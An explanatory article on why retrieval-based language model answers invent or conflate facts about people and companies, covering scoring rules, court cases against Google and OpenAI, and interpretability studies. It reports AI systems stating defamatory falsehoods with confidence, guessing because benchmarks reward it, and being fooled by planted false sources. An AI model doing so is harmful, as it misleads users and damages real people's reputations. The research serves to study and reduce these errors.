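# Invented biographies and facts in language model answers built from retrieved text, and how retrieval design changes the error rate

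## How a language model answers from retrieved text, and what counts as an invented fact

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches text from a store of documents and gives it to a language model along with a question, and the model writes its answer from that text. Researchers proposed the method under this name in 2020, and many chatbots now use it to answer from company files, news archives or the web. It gives a model access to documents that are private or newer than its training data, and it lets a reader check the answer against a source. A RAG system can still give false answers, such as inventing a career, attributing one person's history to someone else with the same name, or replying that it found nothing when the answer was in its files.

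A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which words are likely to come next. It writes by repeating that calculation, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers (its parameters) until its predictions fit. What it retains from training is called its parametric memory. Nobody can look a person up in this memory, because a fact about a person is stored only as an influence on which words the model calculates to be likely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) adds that the training text isn't labeled true or false, so it provides only examples of fluent language. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows regular patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of their colleague Adam Tauman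 Kalai, it gave three different wrong dates.

### From documents to an answer

RAG puts relevant text in front of the model so that less depends on parametric memory. The usual steps are these:

1. Before anyone asks a question, the operator splits the documents into chunks, short pieces of perhaps a paragraph each, and builds an index of them.
2. When a question arrives, a search program uses the index to pick out a handful of chunks.
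3. The software pastes those chunks into the prompt (the text the model receives) next to the question, often with an instruction to answer only from the passages.
4. The model generates an answer. Its parametric memory stays active while it does so, and nothing in the wording marks which parts came from the passages and which from training.
5. Some systems then check the answer against the passages before showing it to the user.

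Early mistakes affect later steps. If the operator's software splits an article between two sentences, the split can separate "she" from the name it refers to, and the model may never receive the two together.

Vector search, one of two kinds of search that matter here, turns each chunk and the question into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings are close together. It then returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

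Graph retrieval follows connections, such as a "director of" relation from a person to a company in a knowledge graph, or a link from a paragraph to the rest of its article in a document graph. Many systems first use vector search to find the closest chunks, then follow connections from those.

### Ana Ruiz of Harbor Bank

A made-up case is useful for telling the errors apart. Ana Ruiz, Harbor Bank and every other name in it are fictional. A user asks, "Where did Ana Ruiz of Harbor Bank work before 2019?" The document store holds three passages that bear on the question:

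- Passage A: "Ana Ruiz became Harbor Bank's finance director in 2019."
- Passage B, from the same article: "She had spent seven years at Northway."
- Passage C, from a different source, describes the career of another Ana Ruiz, a chemist who spent the 2010s at Corvin Laboratories.

The right answer is Northway, and finding it requires both passages. Passage A links the name to the bank and the year, and Passage B gives the employer but no name. A question like this, whose answer requires joining facts from several places, is called a multi-hop question. Together, the passages are sufficient context, meaning text that contains enough for a definite answer, but only if the model can tell that they come from the same article. Otherwise, Passage B could be about any woman.

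| Answer | Type | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| "She worked at Northway." | Right | Passages A and B, joined |
| "She worked at Calder Trust." | Fabrication | No passage, and false |
| "She worked at Corvin Laboratories." | Conflation | Passage C, true of the chemist |
| "The documents do not give her earlier employer." | Refusal | No employer stated |

A fabrication is a stated fact that is false and that no retrieved source supports. A conflation takes a true fact about one person or organisation and attaches it to another. Conflations may be harder for readers to catch, because the cited source can be genuine. If an answer says that Ana Ruiz worked at Corvin Laboratories, but confuses her with another woman of the same name, the citation will lead to a real document about an Ana Ruiz who did work there. An identifier, a code that belongs to exactly one person, would distinguish the two women.

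Whether a refusal is a failure depends on what text the model received. If the search returned only A and C, refusing is the best reply available. If it returned A and B with their common source marked, the model had enough material to answer, and the refusal is a failure.

If the question leaves out "of Harbor Bank", a model that answers directly is picking one of the two women. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on questions that lacked their referent in this way, and 52.0% of the answers they gave were wrong. Only 27 of 471 such answers (5.7%) stated which referent the model had assumed or noted that context was missing. Across the whole test, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge to warn the reader. Hedged answers were wrong more often (64.0%) than unhedged ones, but 40.2% of unhedged answers were still wrong.

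### Faithful answers and true answers

An answer is faithful if the retrieved text supports it, and true if it matches the facts. The two usually go together, but an answer can be either one without the other.

Suppose the article is wrong, and Ruiz spent those seven years at a firm called Eastmere. A system that answers "Northway" has reported its source correctly, so the answer is faithful but false. Now suppose the article is accurate but the search returns only Passage A. If the model still answers "Northway", from a trace of the story in its training data or by luck, the answer is true but nothing in the retrieved text supports it.

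Researchers have used the word "hallucination" for both kinds of failure. According to *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the word entered the field through work on automatic summaries, where it meant content unfaithful to the input document. With large language models, its meaning widened to include factual errors, faulty logic and departures from what the user wanted. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a common division between "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and "extrinsic" ones, which contradict the training data or external reality.

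The same answer can count as a success or a failure, depending on the standard. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models unreliable passages and counted every answer as a failure, even one that matched the correct answer. It reports those matches separately as "correct overrides". This is reasonable for a test of whether models detect bad text, because a correct answer may have been chance. But someone who only wanted to know where Ruiz had worked would count a correct answer as a success.

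The Eastmere answer is wrong, but it is not a fabrication under the definition above, which requires both failures at once. The error was already in the article, so a better model or a better search would have repeated it.

### What a wrong answer costs

Counting right answers is not enough to compare two systems, because the other responses can be mostly refusals or mostly falsehoods. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models retain about people, places and other entities, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave descriptions that matched the entity for 38.80% of questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama refused about 31% of questions and Gemma refused under 3%.

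A simple rule takes all three outcomes into account:

$$\text{score} = \text{right} - \lambda \times \text{wrong}$$

Here "right" and "wrong" are shares of all questions, a refusal is worth 0, and λ (lambda) is the cost of one wrong answer measured in right answers. The rule implies a policy for when to answer. Let p be the chance that an answer is right. Answering earns 1 with probability p and loses λ with probability 1 − p, so its expected score is

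$$p - \lambda(1-p).$$

Refusing earns 0. Answering is therefore the better choice only when p − λ(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p(1 + λ) > λ, or

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The threshold is 1/2 when λ = 1 and 3/4 when λ = 3. Suppose Passage B arrives without its article's title, and there is a 60% chance that "she" is Ruiz of Harbor Bank. At λ = 1, answering "Northway" has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the system should answer. At λ = 3, the larger penalty for an error lowers the expected score to 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 on the same evidence, so the system should refuse.

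Setting λ = 0 gives plain accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. The threshold drops to zero, so guessing scores better on average than refusing, even if the guess is a random birthday with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold and find that most popular benchmarks score models by plain accuracy. They propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it. (Their 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.) They also noted in the preprint that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive.

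Their 2026 paper includes results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three rows below are the published figures, and the rest are calculated from them, with scores given per 100 questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Refused | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score at λ = 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score at λ = 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |
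| Wrong ÷ all questions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Wrong ÷ questions attempted | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 24.8% | 96.7% |

GPT-5-mini is less accurate than o4-mini but scores far better under either penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also ran both models with a prompt saying that errors would not be penalized. GPT-5-mini's refusals fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its right answers rose by about 6 percentage points, enough to overtake o4-mini, but its wrong answers rose by about 56 points, so it would have got most of the questions it had been refusing wrong.

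Both models have negative scores under this rule, so a program that refused every question would beat them with a score of 0. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same problem in *AA-Omniscience*, their test of factual recall, whose main index is this rule with λ = 1, multiplied by 100. A model that never answered would have placed fourth of the 36 they tested. Scores under this rule should therefore be reported with the share of right answers.

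### Three rates with one name

Each of the last three rows of the table gives a figure that someone publishes, or could publish, as a "hallucination rate". In a single run of GPT-5-mini, these figures were 20.8%, 56.5% and 24.8%.

Dividing wrong answers by all questions gives the chance that a person who asks a question will get a false answer. OpenAI uses the term this way, and so does *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026). Dividing by the questions the model attempted gives the chance that an answer it gives is false. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* also reports this figure, but calls it the answered error rate. Dividing by the questions the model did not answer correctly gives the share of those questions that it answered wrongly instead of refusing. Jackson and colleagues, who include partly right answers in the denominator, use this definition, and so does *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of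 memory systems for healthcare assistants.

This last version can rise when retrieval improves, even if the system gives no more wrong answers than before. For example, a system might answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, answer 10 incorrectly, and refuse 40. If a better search then turns 30 of the refusals into correct answers and changes nothing else, wrong answers stay at 10% of all questions and fall from 16.7% to 11.1% of questions attempted. But they rise from 20% to 50% of questions not answered correctly.

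Writers sometimes use the wrong denominator for the hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the AA-Omniscience rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports 54% accuracy and an 88% rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both be shares of all answers. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions that were not answered correctly, so the model was wrong on roughly 40% of all questions. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test, Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% of questions right and about 5% wrong.

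Some studies define hallucination differently. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses the word to mean answering when the system should have refused. One of its tests consists of 100 questions with no supporting text, where every answer counts as a hallucination even if it is true.

Sometimes a hallucination rate is published without a definition. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 listed a rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the accompanying technical document gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and omitted even the number of test questions. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra's 4.2% is better or worse than Gemini's 11%.

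## False statements about real people and companies

Most of the public cases involve Google's AI Overviews, the short generated answers that appear above the ordinary results of many Google searches. They use RAG on a very large scale and show links to some of the retrieved web pages beside each answer.

The seven cases here can't be used to calculate an error rate. Each became known because the falsehood did serious damage, or because a journalist or the FBI was already investigating. People don't usually sue over a refusal or a minor error such as a wrong birthday, and nobody has counted the searches that gave correct answers. Six of the seven cases involve Google, probably more because so many people use its search engine than because of how its models compare with others.

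Outsiders can't see which passages the model received, so they can only infer which stage failed from the answer's wording and the pages it links to.

### One company's record under another's name

The best-documented case is from Germany. Google's autocomplete suggests the German word for "scam" to people who type the name of Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop. In January 2026, a search for the two together produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as having a reputation for dubious business practices. The same search six days later produced a similar text, and both ended with advice for victims. Between them, the two overviews contained claims that the publisher lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, billed them for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never happened, and changed its name to be harder to identify.

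The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different company. The publisher's name appears nowhere in it.

The publisher and a subsidiary sued Google. LG München I (2026), the regional court that heard the case, found that the claim about phone calls recognisably came from the law firm's article. This is about as clear a conflation as any on the public record, although the court did not need to decide whether the article was right about the other company. A later overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. Retrieval and generation both seem to have failed. The search returned a page that matched "scam" but concerned the wrong business, and the model then wrote as if the page were about the publisher.

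The accusation about changing names may have come from the same mix-up. A model given a question about one company and an article about another can reconcile them by treating the two companies as one business with two names. This is a guess, however, and Google told the court that customers in online forums had complained about changes of name and web address.

Other parts of the overviews may have accurately reflected customer reviews. Google produced reviews complaining of unfriendly service and paid subscriptions that never arrived, and claims such as the failure to unlock paid digital content could have come from reviews like these. The court said that anonymous reviews don't establish that a claim is true. Because the claims were so damaging, Google had to prove them, and the court treated them as untrue when Google failed to do so. The publishers supplied a sworn statement that the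 supposed link to the other company did not exist, and Google offered nothing substantial against it.

German law normally makes a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The Munich court declined to extend that protection to AI Overviews. It held that the text was Google's own statement, because Google's system had evaluated the search results, arranged them under its own headings and added claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google could have compared the overview with those pages but hadn't done so even after the publishers complained on February 2, and a search eight days later still returned much the same text. The court also noted that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue over such claims, since the linked websites had never made them.

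On May 28, 2026, the court issued an interim injunction against most of the statements. It refused to block the claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, because they hadn't shown that this was false. Google plans to appeal and described the errors as "specific and narrow", as So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view of AI search summaries. It rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites and that the operator only supplies the technical framework. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, favours the Berlin approach. The claims were different enough that both decisions could stand,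 but the courts disagree about what an ordinary reader takes an overview to be. Munich isn't alone in its view, since Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, counts two German courts that now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech.

### A life sentence credited to Wikipedia

James Keene's case against Google looks like another conflation, though the evidence for this is thinner. In 1997 Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy and received a ten-year sentence. The FBI wanted evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and Keene agreed to act as its informant behind bars in return for a pardon. Hall was later convicted, and Keene's conviction was expunged. Keene's memoir about this became the television series *Black Bird*.

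Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the court's account of what Keene alleges. In May and June 2025, Google searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" returned overviews saying he was serving life without parole, and one said he had murdered three women. A search for "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" returned an overview saying he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. Each overview cited a Wikipedia page that contained none of these statements. Keene says he complained three times, and each time Google apologised and blamed its AI.

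Nobody has established where the life sentence came from. Hall is the obvious candidate, since a life sentence for several murders fits a suspected serial killer far better than the man who informed on him. If so, the model confused two men who have different names but are part of the same story, and a page about either would probably name both. The search would then have correctly found a page about Keene, and the model would have made the error when writing the answer. The claim may also have come from a different page or from the model's parametric memory, with the software attaching the Wikipedia link afterwards.

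On September 14, 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal district court in northern Illinois let the claim proceed over three of the four overviews. The fourth contained the statement that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking". At this stage a court takes the plaintiff's account of the facts as true, so Durkin did not find that Google had defamed anyone. Google argued that a standard disclaimer tells users that overviews may contain mistakes, but Keene's lawyers ran test searches and saw no disclaimer, so Durkin left that dispute for later.

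Google also argued that readers could follow the link and see the error. Judge Durkin answered that most would have no reason to, because readers take a citation as a sign that the overview summarises facts they could verify, so further research seems unnecessary. This is a problem for the view that source links are a safeguard, because here the link allegedly helped make the falsehood believable.

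Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint that Keene filed on October 14. Keene now alleges that the Butner statement appeared again in June 2026, that an overview in July called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and that one in September said he got ten years "in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy". The September statement is much closer to the truth than a life sentence for murder, since Keene did receive ten years for a drug conspiracy. But the court's account puts the guilty plea in 1997, and Keene says that he never sold guns or faced a weapons charge. If these quotations are accurate, the error had changed from what looks like another man's sentence to false details added to Keene's own record. Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October.

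A Minnesota business, Wolf River Electric, makes a similar complaint about citations. It alleges that an AI Overview contained a claim that the state's attorney general had sued it, and that none of the linked pages mentioned such a lawsuit. It is unclear whether the attorney general had sued another company described in those pages, which would make the error a conflation like the one in Munich rather than a fabrication. The case has produced little law so far. A federal court sent it back to state court after finding that Google had missed a key deadline, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*.

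### Accusations with no document behind them

In the Keene case, Google relied on an earlier ruling about ChatGPT. In 2023 a journalist researching a lawsuit that involved the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, asked the chatbot to summarise a legal document. The answer allegedly suggested that Mark Walters, a radio host, was embezzling from the group. Walters sued OpenAI. Brown and Hummel (2024) reported in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* that a Georgia court had let the case go ahead.

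OpenAI won in 2025, partly on the reasoning that a reader in the journalist's position couldn't have taken the output for fact. The journalist had received invented answers from the chatbot before, had seen several disclaimers, and had received replies that it could not provide the information requested. Those replies suggest that the model never had the document and composed a summary from parametric memory. If so, retrieval played no part, and the model invented the accusation. Durkin thought the situation "wholly distinct" from Keene's, because someone who types a name into Google is looking for facts and hasn't asked a chatbot to write anything.

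The lawsuit that Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, brought against Google is harder to classify. Starbuck's *Complaint* (2025) describes a "biography" that Google's AI tools gave to people who asked about him. The Delaware court's opinion, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), lists 22 alleged statements from August to October 2025. They include a 2001 assault conviction, a career in the adult film industry, a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg, and abuse of an ex-wife who, Starbuck says, doesn't exist. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true. It says Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to make them "hallucinate" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

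The opinion groups several Google products together as "Google AI", so it is hard to tell which answers, if any, drew on web pages. Starbuck alleges that the sources given for the claims were also invented. If so, they most likely came from parametric memory, since a search program can return only documents that exist, while a model can make up a plausible headline and attach a newspaper's name to it. Most of the items would then be fabrications in the strict sense. On July 24, 2026, the court refused to dismiss the case, but it did not decide whether the allegations are true. At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win.

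Starbuck alleges that, according to Google's own AI, false statements about him were shown to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he can't describe its AI as routinely wrong and then rely on its output for this claim. The objection is fair as far as the number is concerned, whatever the merits of the rest of the case. A language model has no obvious access to data on how many people have read its answers, so the figure may also be invented, even though it looks as if it came from a server log.

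### Faithful summaries of false sources

In the two remaining cases the falsehood was already online, so the model may have worked as its designers intended. Justin Elliott, a reporter at the investigative news organisation ProPublica, was about to publish a story on a Texas businessman who had struggled for years to fund an oil refinery. A late check turned up another of the man's companies, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. According to its website, it had more than 850 employees, six storage hubs around the world and executives with long careers in energy. Elliott briefly thought the investigation had missed a multinational.

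ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) describes a company that exists on paper but whose website appears to be entirely fictional. There was no trace of its executives online. Its Texas phone numbers were dead, and they also appeared in listings for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. The site's code contained a leftover note that its maker could request a missing feature "in your next prompt", and the domain registration led to a firm that sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month.

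Elliott had also asked Google what the company was, and the AI Overview seemed to confirm the website's account. When the reporter searched for an award the company claimed to have won, the overview listed it among "recent notable recipients". Like the Eastmere answer in the Ana Ruiz example, the overview was faithful to its source but false. The executives' biographies had already been invented, apparently by the software that built the site, when the model that wrote the overview received them as retrieved text. The error was in the choice of sources, so a program that checked the overview against the website would have found nothing wrong.

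The FBI describes a similar error in a fraud case. It alleges that an Oregon man posed on dating apps as an injured receiver for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, and that he and an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. When some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up, search engines and AI "occasionally" confirmed that he was a real 49ers player, according to the FBI's court document, quoted by Dupré (2026) in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*.

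The court document attributes the errors to false claims on his social media accounts, which he used to support the persona, although "poisoned" suggests that he planted pages for Google to find. If the model was summarising those posts, it may have reported them accurately. It had no check against a source that he didn't control, such as the team's list of players. He then allegedly used the mistake. In a since-deleted Instagram post about his "NFL Journey", he shared screenshots of an AI Overview describing him as "a wide receiver for the San Francisco 49ers".

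## Why models guess about people they barely know

Mark Walters and Robby Starbuck both sued over accusations that probably came from a model's parametric memory, since no document seems to have contained them. A RAG system can make the same kind of error, because when its search returns nothing useful about a person, the model has to either refuse or write something from memory. Which it does depends partly on what it retained about the person and partly on how familiar the name is, and a name can be familiar even when the model retained little about the person.

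### Facts without a pattern

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining fits a base model to a huge collection of text, so that the model is about as likely to continue a sentence in a given way as the text is. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and sometimes refuses. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala argued that pretraining produces invented facts even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to cover questions and "I don't know" replies.

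Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting true statements from false ones. The sorting task mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random false ones. Any language model can do it, if a statement counts as true whenever the model gives it more than a set probability. Correct spellings are easy to sort from misspellings, so the minimum error rate for spelling is near zero. But if the training text never gives someone's birthday, the model will sort true and false dates wrongly half the time. Doubling that rate gives a minimum near 100%, so nearly every birthday the model writes for such a person will be wrong.

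Nobody can count the people a text leaves out, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often they will come up. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species that appear only once in the notebook, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will be a new species. Facts that appear only once in training give the same kind of estimate, and the bound uses them:

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

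Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of those examples that answer a question no other example answers. W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. δ (delta) measures how badly calibrated the model is. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

If 20% of 100 million birthday examples are one-offs and δ is zero, the corrections are 0.0055 and 0.0146, so the error rate is at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that would come close to this bound, with an error rate of at most 20.1%. With only 10,000 examples, the correction for sample size would be 0.90, which would make the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

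The model could memorise the birthday of every person who appears once in the training text and still make all the errors the bound requires, on people who never appear there. The error rate is an average weighted by how often each question comes up in that text, where Einstein's birthday appears many times, so someone who asks only about obscure people should expect a higher rate.

The theorem assumes error-free text, one way of writing each fact, and answers that are random and independent. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text and varied wording to raise the rate. Patterns in the facts would lower it, and careers have more of them than birthdays do. A finance director, for example, has probably worked in finance before. This makes a guess about a career more plausible, but only sometimes more accurate.

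Calibration is the condition that matters most in practice. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. The theorem needs only a weak version of this, at a single probability threshold. Pretraining tends to produce it, because if raising or lowering the model's probabilities across that threshold would improve its predictions, training would already have done so. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training can make the assistant refuse where the base model would have written a date.

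In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how hallucination depends on calibration and the share of facts seen only once by varying both directly. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that hallucination in their simulations changed with the novelty of the training set, as predicted. Miao and Kearns also reduced hallucination by deliberately worsening the model's calibration, so that it put more probability on facts it had learned well.

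This explanation fits invented references to books and articles less well. Authors repeat their titles on web pages, CVs and publication servers, so few titles should appear only once in the training text, yet models have invented many references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The bound is therefore only a minimum error rate, and a model can still invent a biography for a person whom the training text mentions many times.

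Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, object that the main correction in the original 2023 version grows with the amount of training text unless one adds a further assumption. The bound is therefore uninformative for a large enough collection, and more text might seem to be a cure. They also think calibration is the wrong thing to blame. They prove that under the same basic assumptions, any model that writes statements absent from its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more text alone won't prevent this. Their setting is less realistic, because it has no questions and counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it. Still, the proof implies that making a model less calibrated helps only to the extent that it stops the model from writing new statements it has no basis for.

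### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could teach a model to refuse when it has learned little about a person, but accuracy scores discourage this because a wrong guess scores no lower than a refusal. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank a refusal below an answer with invented facts.

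An experiment in their 2026 paper shows the incentive more clearly. They gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025, with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and refused if they disagreed. The shares of right answers below are published figures, and the shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

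| Model | Right | Right with safeguard | Wrong | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the safeguard, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, which is a good trade for almost anyone asking about a real person. A developer who compared the two versions by accuracy would have rejected the safeguard for all four models. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty they tried. It helped even with no penalty, when they used it to pick the better of two answers instead of to refuse.

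This shows that accuracy scores penalise a useful safeguard, but not how much of the guessing in released models comes from such scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) emphasises this gap. Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to recall the fact and a reward for not refusing, but they don't separate the two by experiment. The later study proposes to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. The model can recall about equally little in both cases, so a difference in its behaviour would have to come from something other than recall.

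Others doubt that better scoring goes far enough. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes both this proposal and AA-Omniscience for not breaking results down by capability. A single score can't distinguish a model that refuses hard questions from one that refuses easy ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that eliminating errors always means losing some useful answers, and that many claimed reductions in errors come only from refusing more often. Testing the safeguard in the table by that standard would mean comparing it with other ways of refusing the same number of questions.

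### How a familiar name prevents a refusal

To refuse at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal of what it can recall. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in Google's Gemma 2 models, which they describe in *Do I Know This Entity?* They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features, recurring patterns in the model's internal activity, that appeared with one group and not the other.

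"Do I Know This Entity? Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models" reports that models have internal features that become active for known entities and others that become active for unknown ones. The same features worked for sports players, films, cities and songs. One feature for unknown entities became active for "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and for "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of Michael Jordan.

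To test whether the model uses this pattern, Ferrando and colleagues changed its strength while the model ran. They asked the smaller Gemma 2 chat model 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it already refused to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it refuse almost all of them. Altering the model's weights so that no part of it could produce that feature made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it turned a refusal about Wilson Brown into an invented answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

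Ferrando and colleagues had found these features in the base model, before it was post-trained to refuse. Pretraining had therefore already produced a signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and post-training seems to have connected that signal to refusals. A base model may guess a birthday even when its internal activity marks the name as unknown.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced more of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name the model didn't recognise. Without the chat format, the model completed a sentence about his sport with "pickleball". In the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no definite record of him.

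The refusal came from a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name suppresses them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". The researchers then intervened in both directions:

- With the "known" features strengthened for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.
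- With the "known answer" features suppressed for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The third person they asked about, the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is the most useful case for understanding invented biographies. The model had clearly learned something about him, but when asked to name one of his papers, it conflated his work with other people's and gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field. The "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the refusal even though the model couldn't supply the fact. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features strongly enough, the model refused. It also refused, without any intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who also co-wrote the study.

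A model can therefore be less likely to invent facts about a complete stranger than about someone it half recognises. This may partly explain the errors about Starbuck, who is prominent enough for the name to be familiar, although nobody outside Google can check. A private person who shares a celebrity's name might set off the same suppression, but neither team tested that.

Lindsey and colleagues caution that this account may be incomplete. Strengthening the "unknown name" features didn't make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to push features well beyond their normal strength to have any effect. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar signal in other companies' models, which makes the basic finding more credible.

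### Checking a biography claim by claim

A biography can contain 20 true statements and one invented conviction, so marking the whole text right or wrong hides how much of it is accurate. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which instead splits a generated biography into single-fact claims, checks each one against the person's Wikipedia article, and reports the share that the article supports.

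Take the sentence "Ana Ruiz is a banker who became Harbor Bank's finance director in 2019 after seven years at Calder Trust." It contains five claims:

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Ruiz is a banker | Yes |
| She became Harbor Bank's finance director | Yes |
| She did so in 2019 | Yes |
| She had worked at Calder Trust | No |
| She spent seven years there | No |

The score is 3/5, or 60%. It measures agreement with Wikipedia, which the test treats as correct. A trivial error counts as much as a false criminal accusation. The score also leaves out people the model refuses to write about, so a model can raise its score by refusing the hard cases.

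In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58%. Its score fell from about 80% for the people who appeared most often in the reference text to 16% for the rarest, as expected from the statistical argument.

By August 2025, the errors had become much less common. In the GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's tests, OpenAI reported the share of false claims on FActScore, which tests biographies, and on two sets of questions about concepts and objects. Without web browsing, all seven models had their highest error rates on biographies. For gpt-5-thinking, the rates were 1.1% for concepts, 1.4% for objects and 3.7% for biographies.

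OpenAI also ran the tests with browsing on, which lets the model retrieve web pages before it writes. The error rates on FActScore were:

| Model | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |

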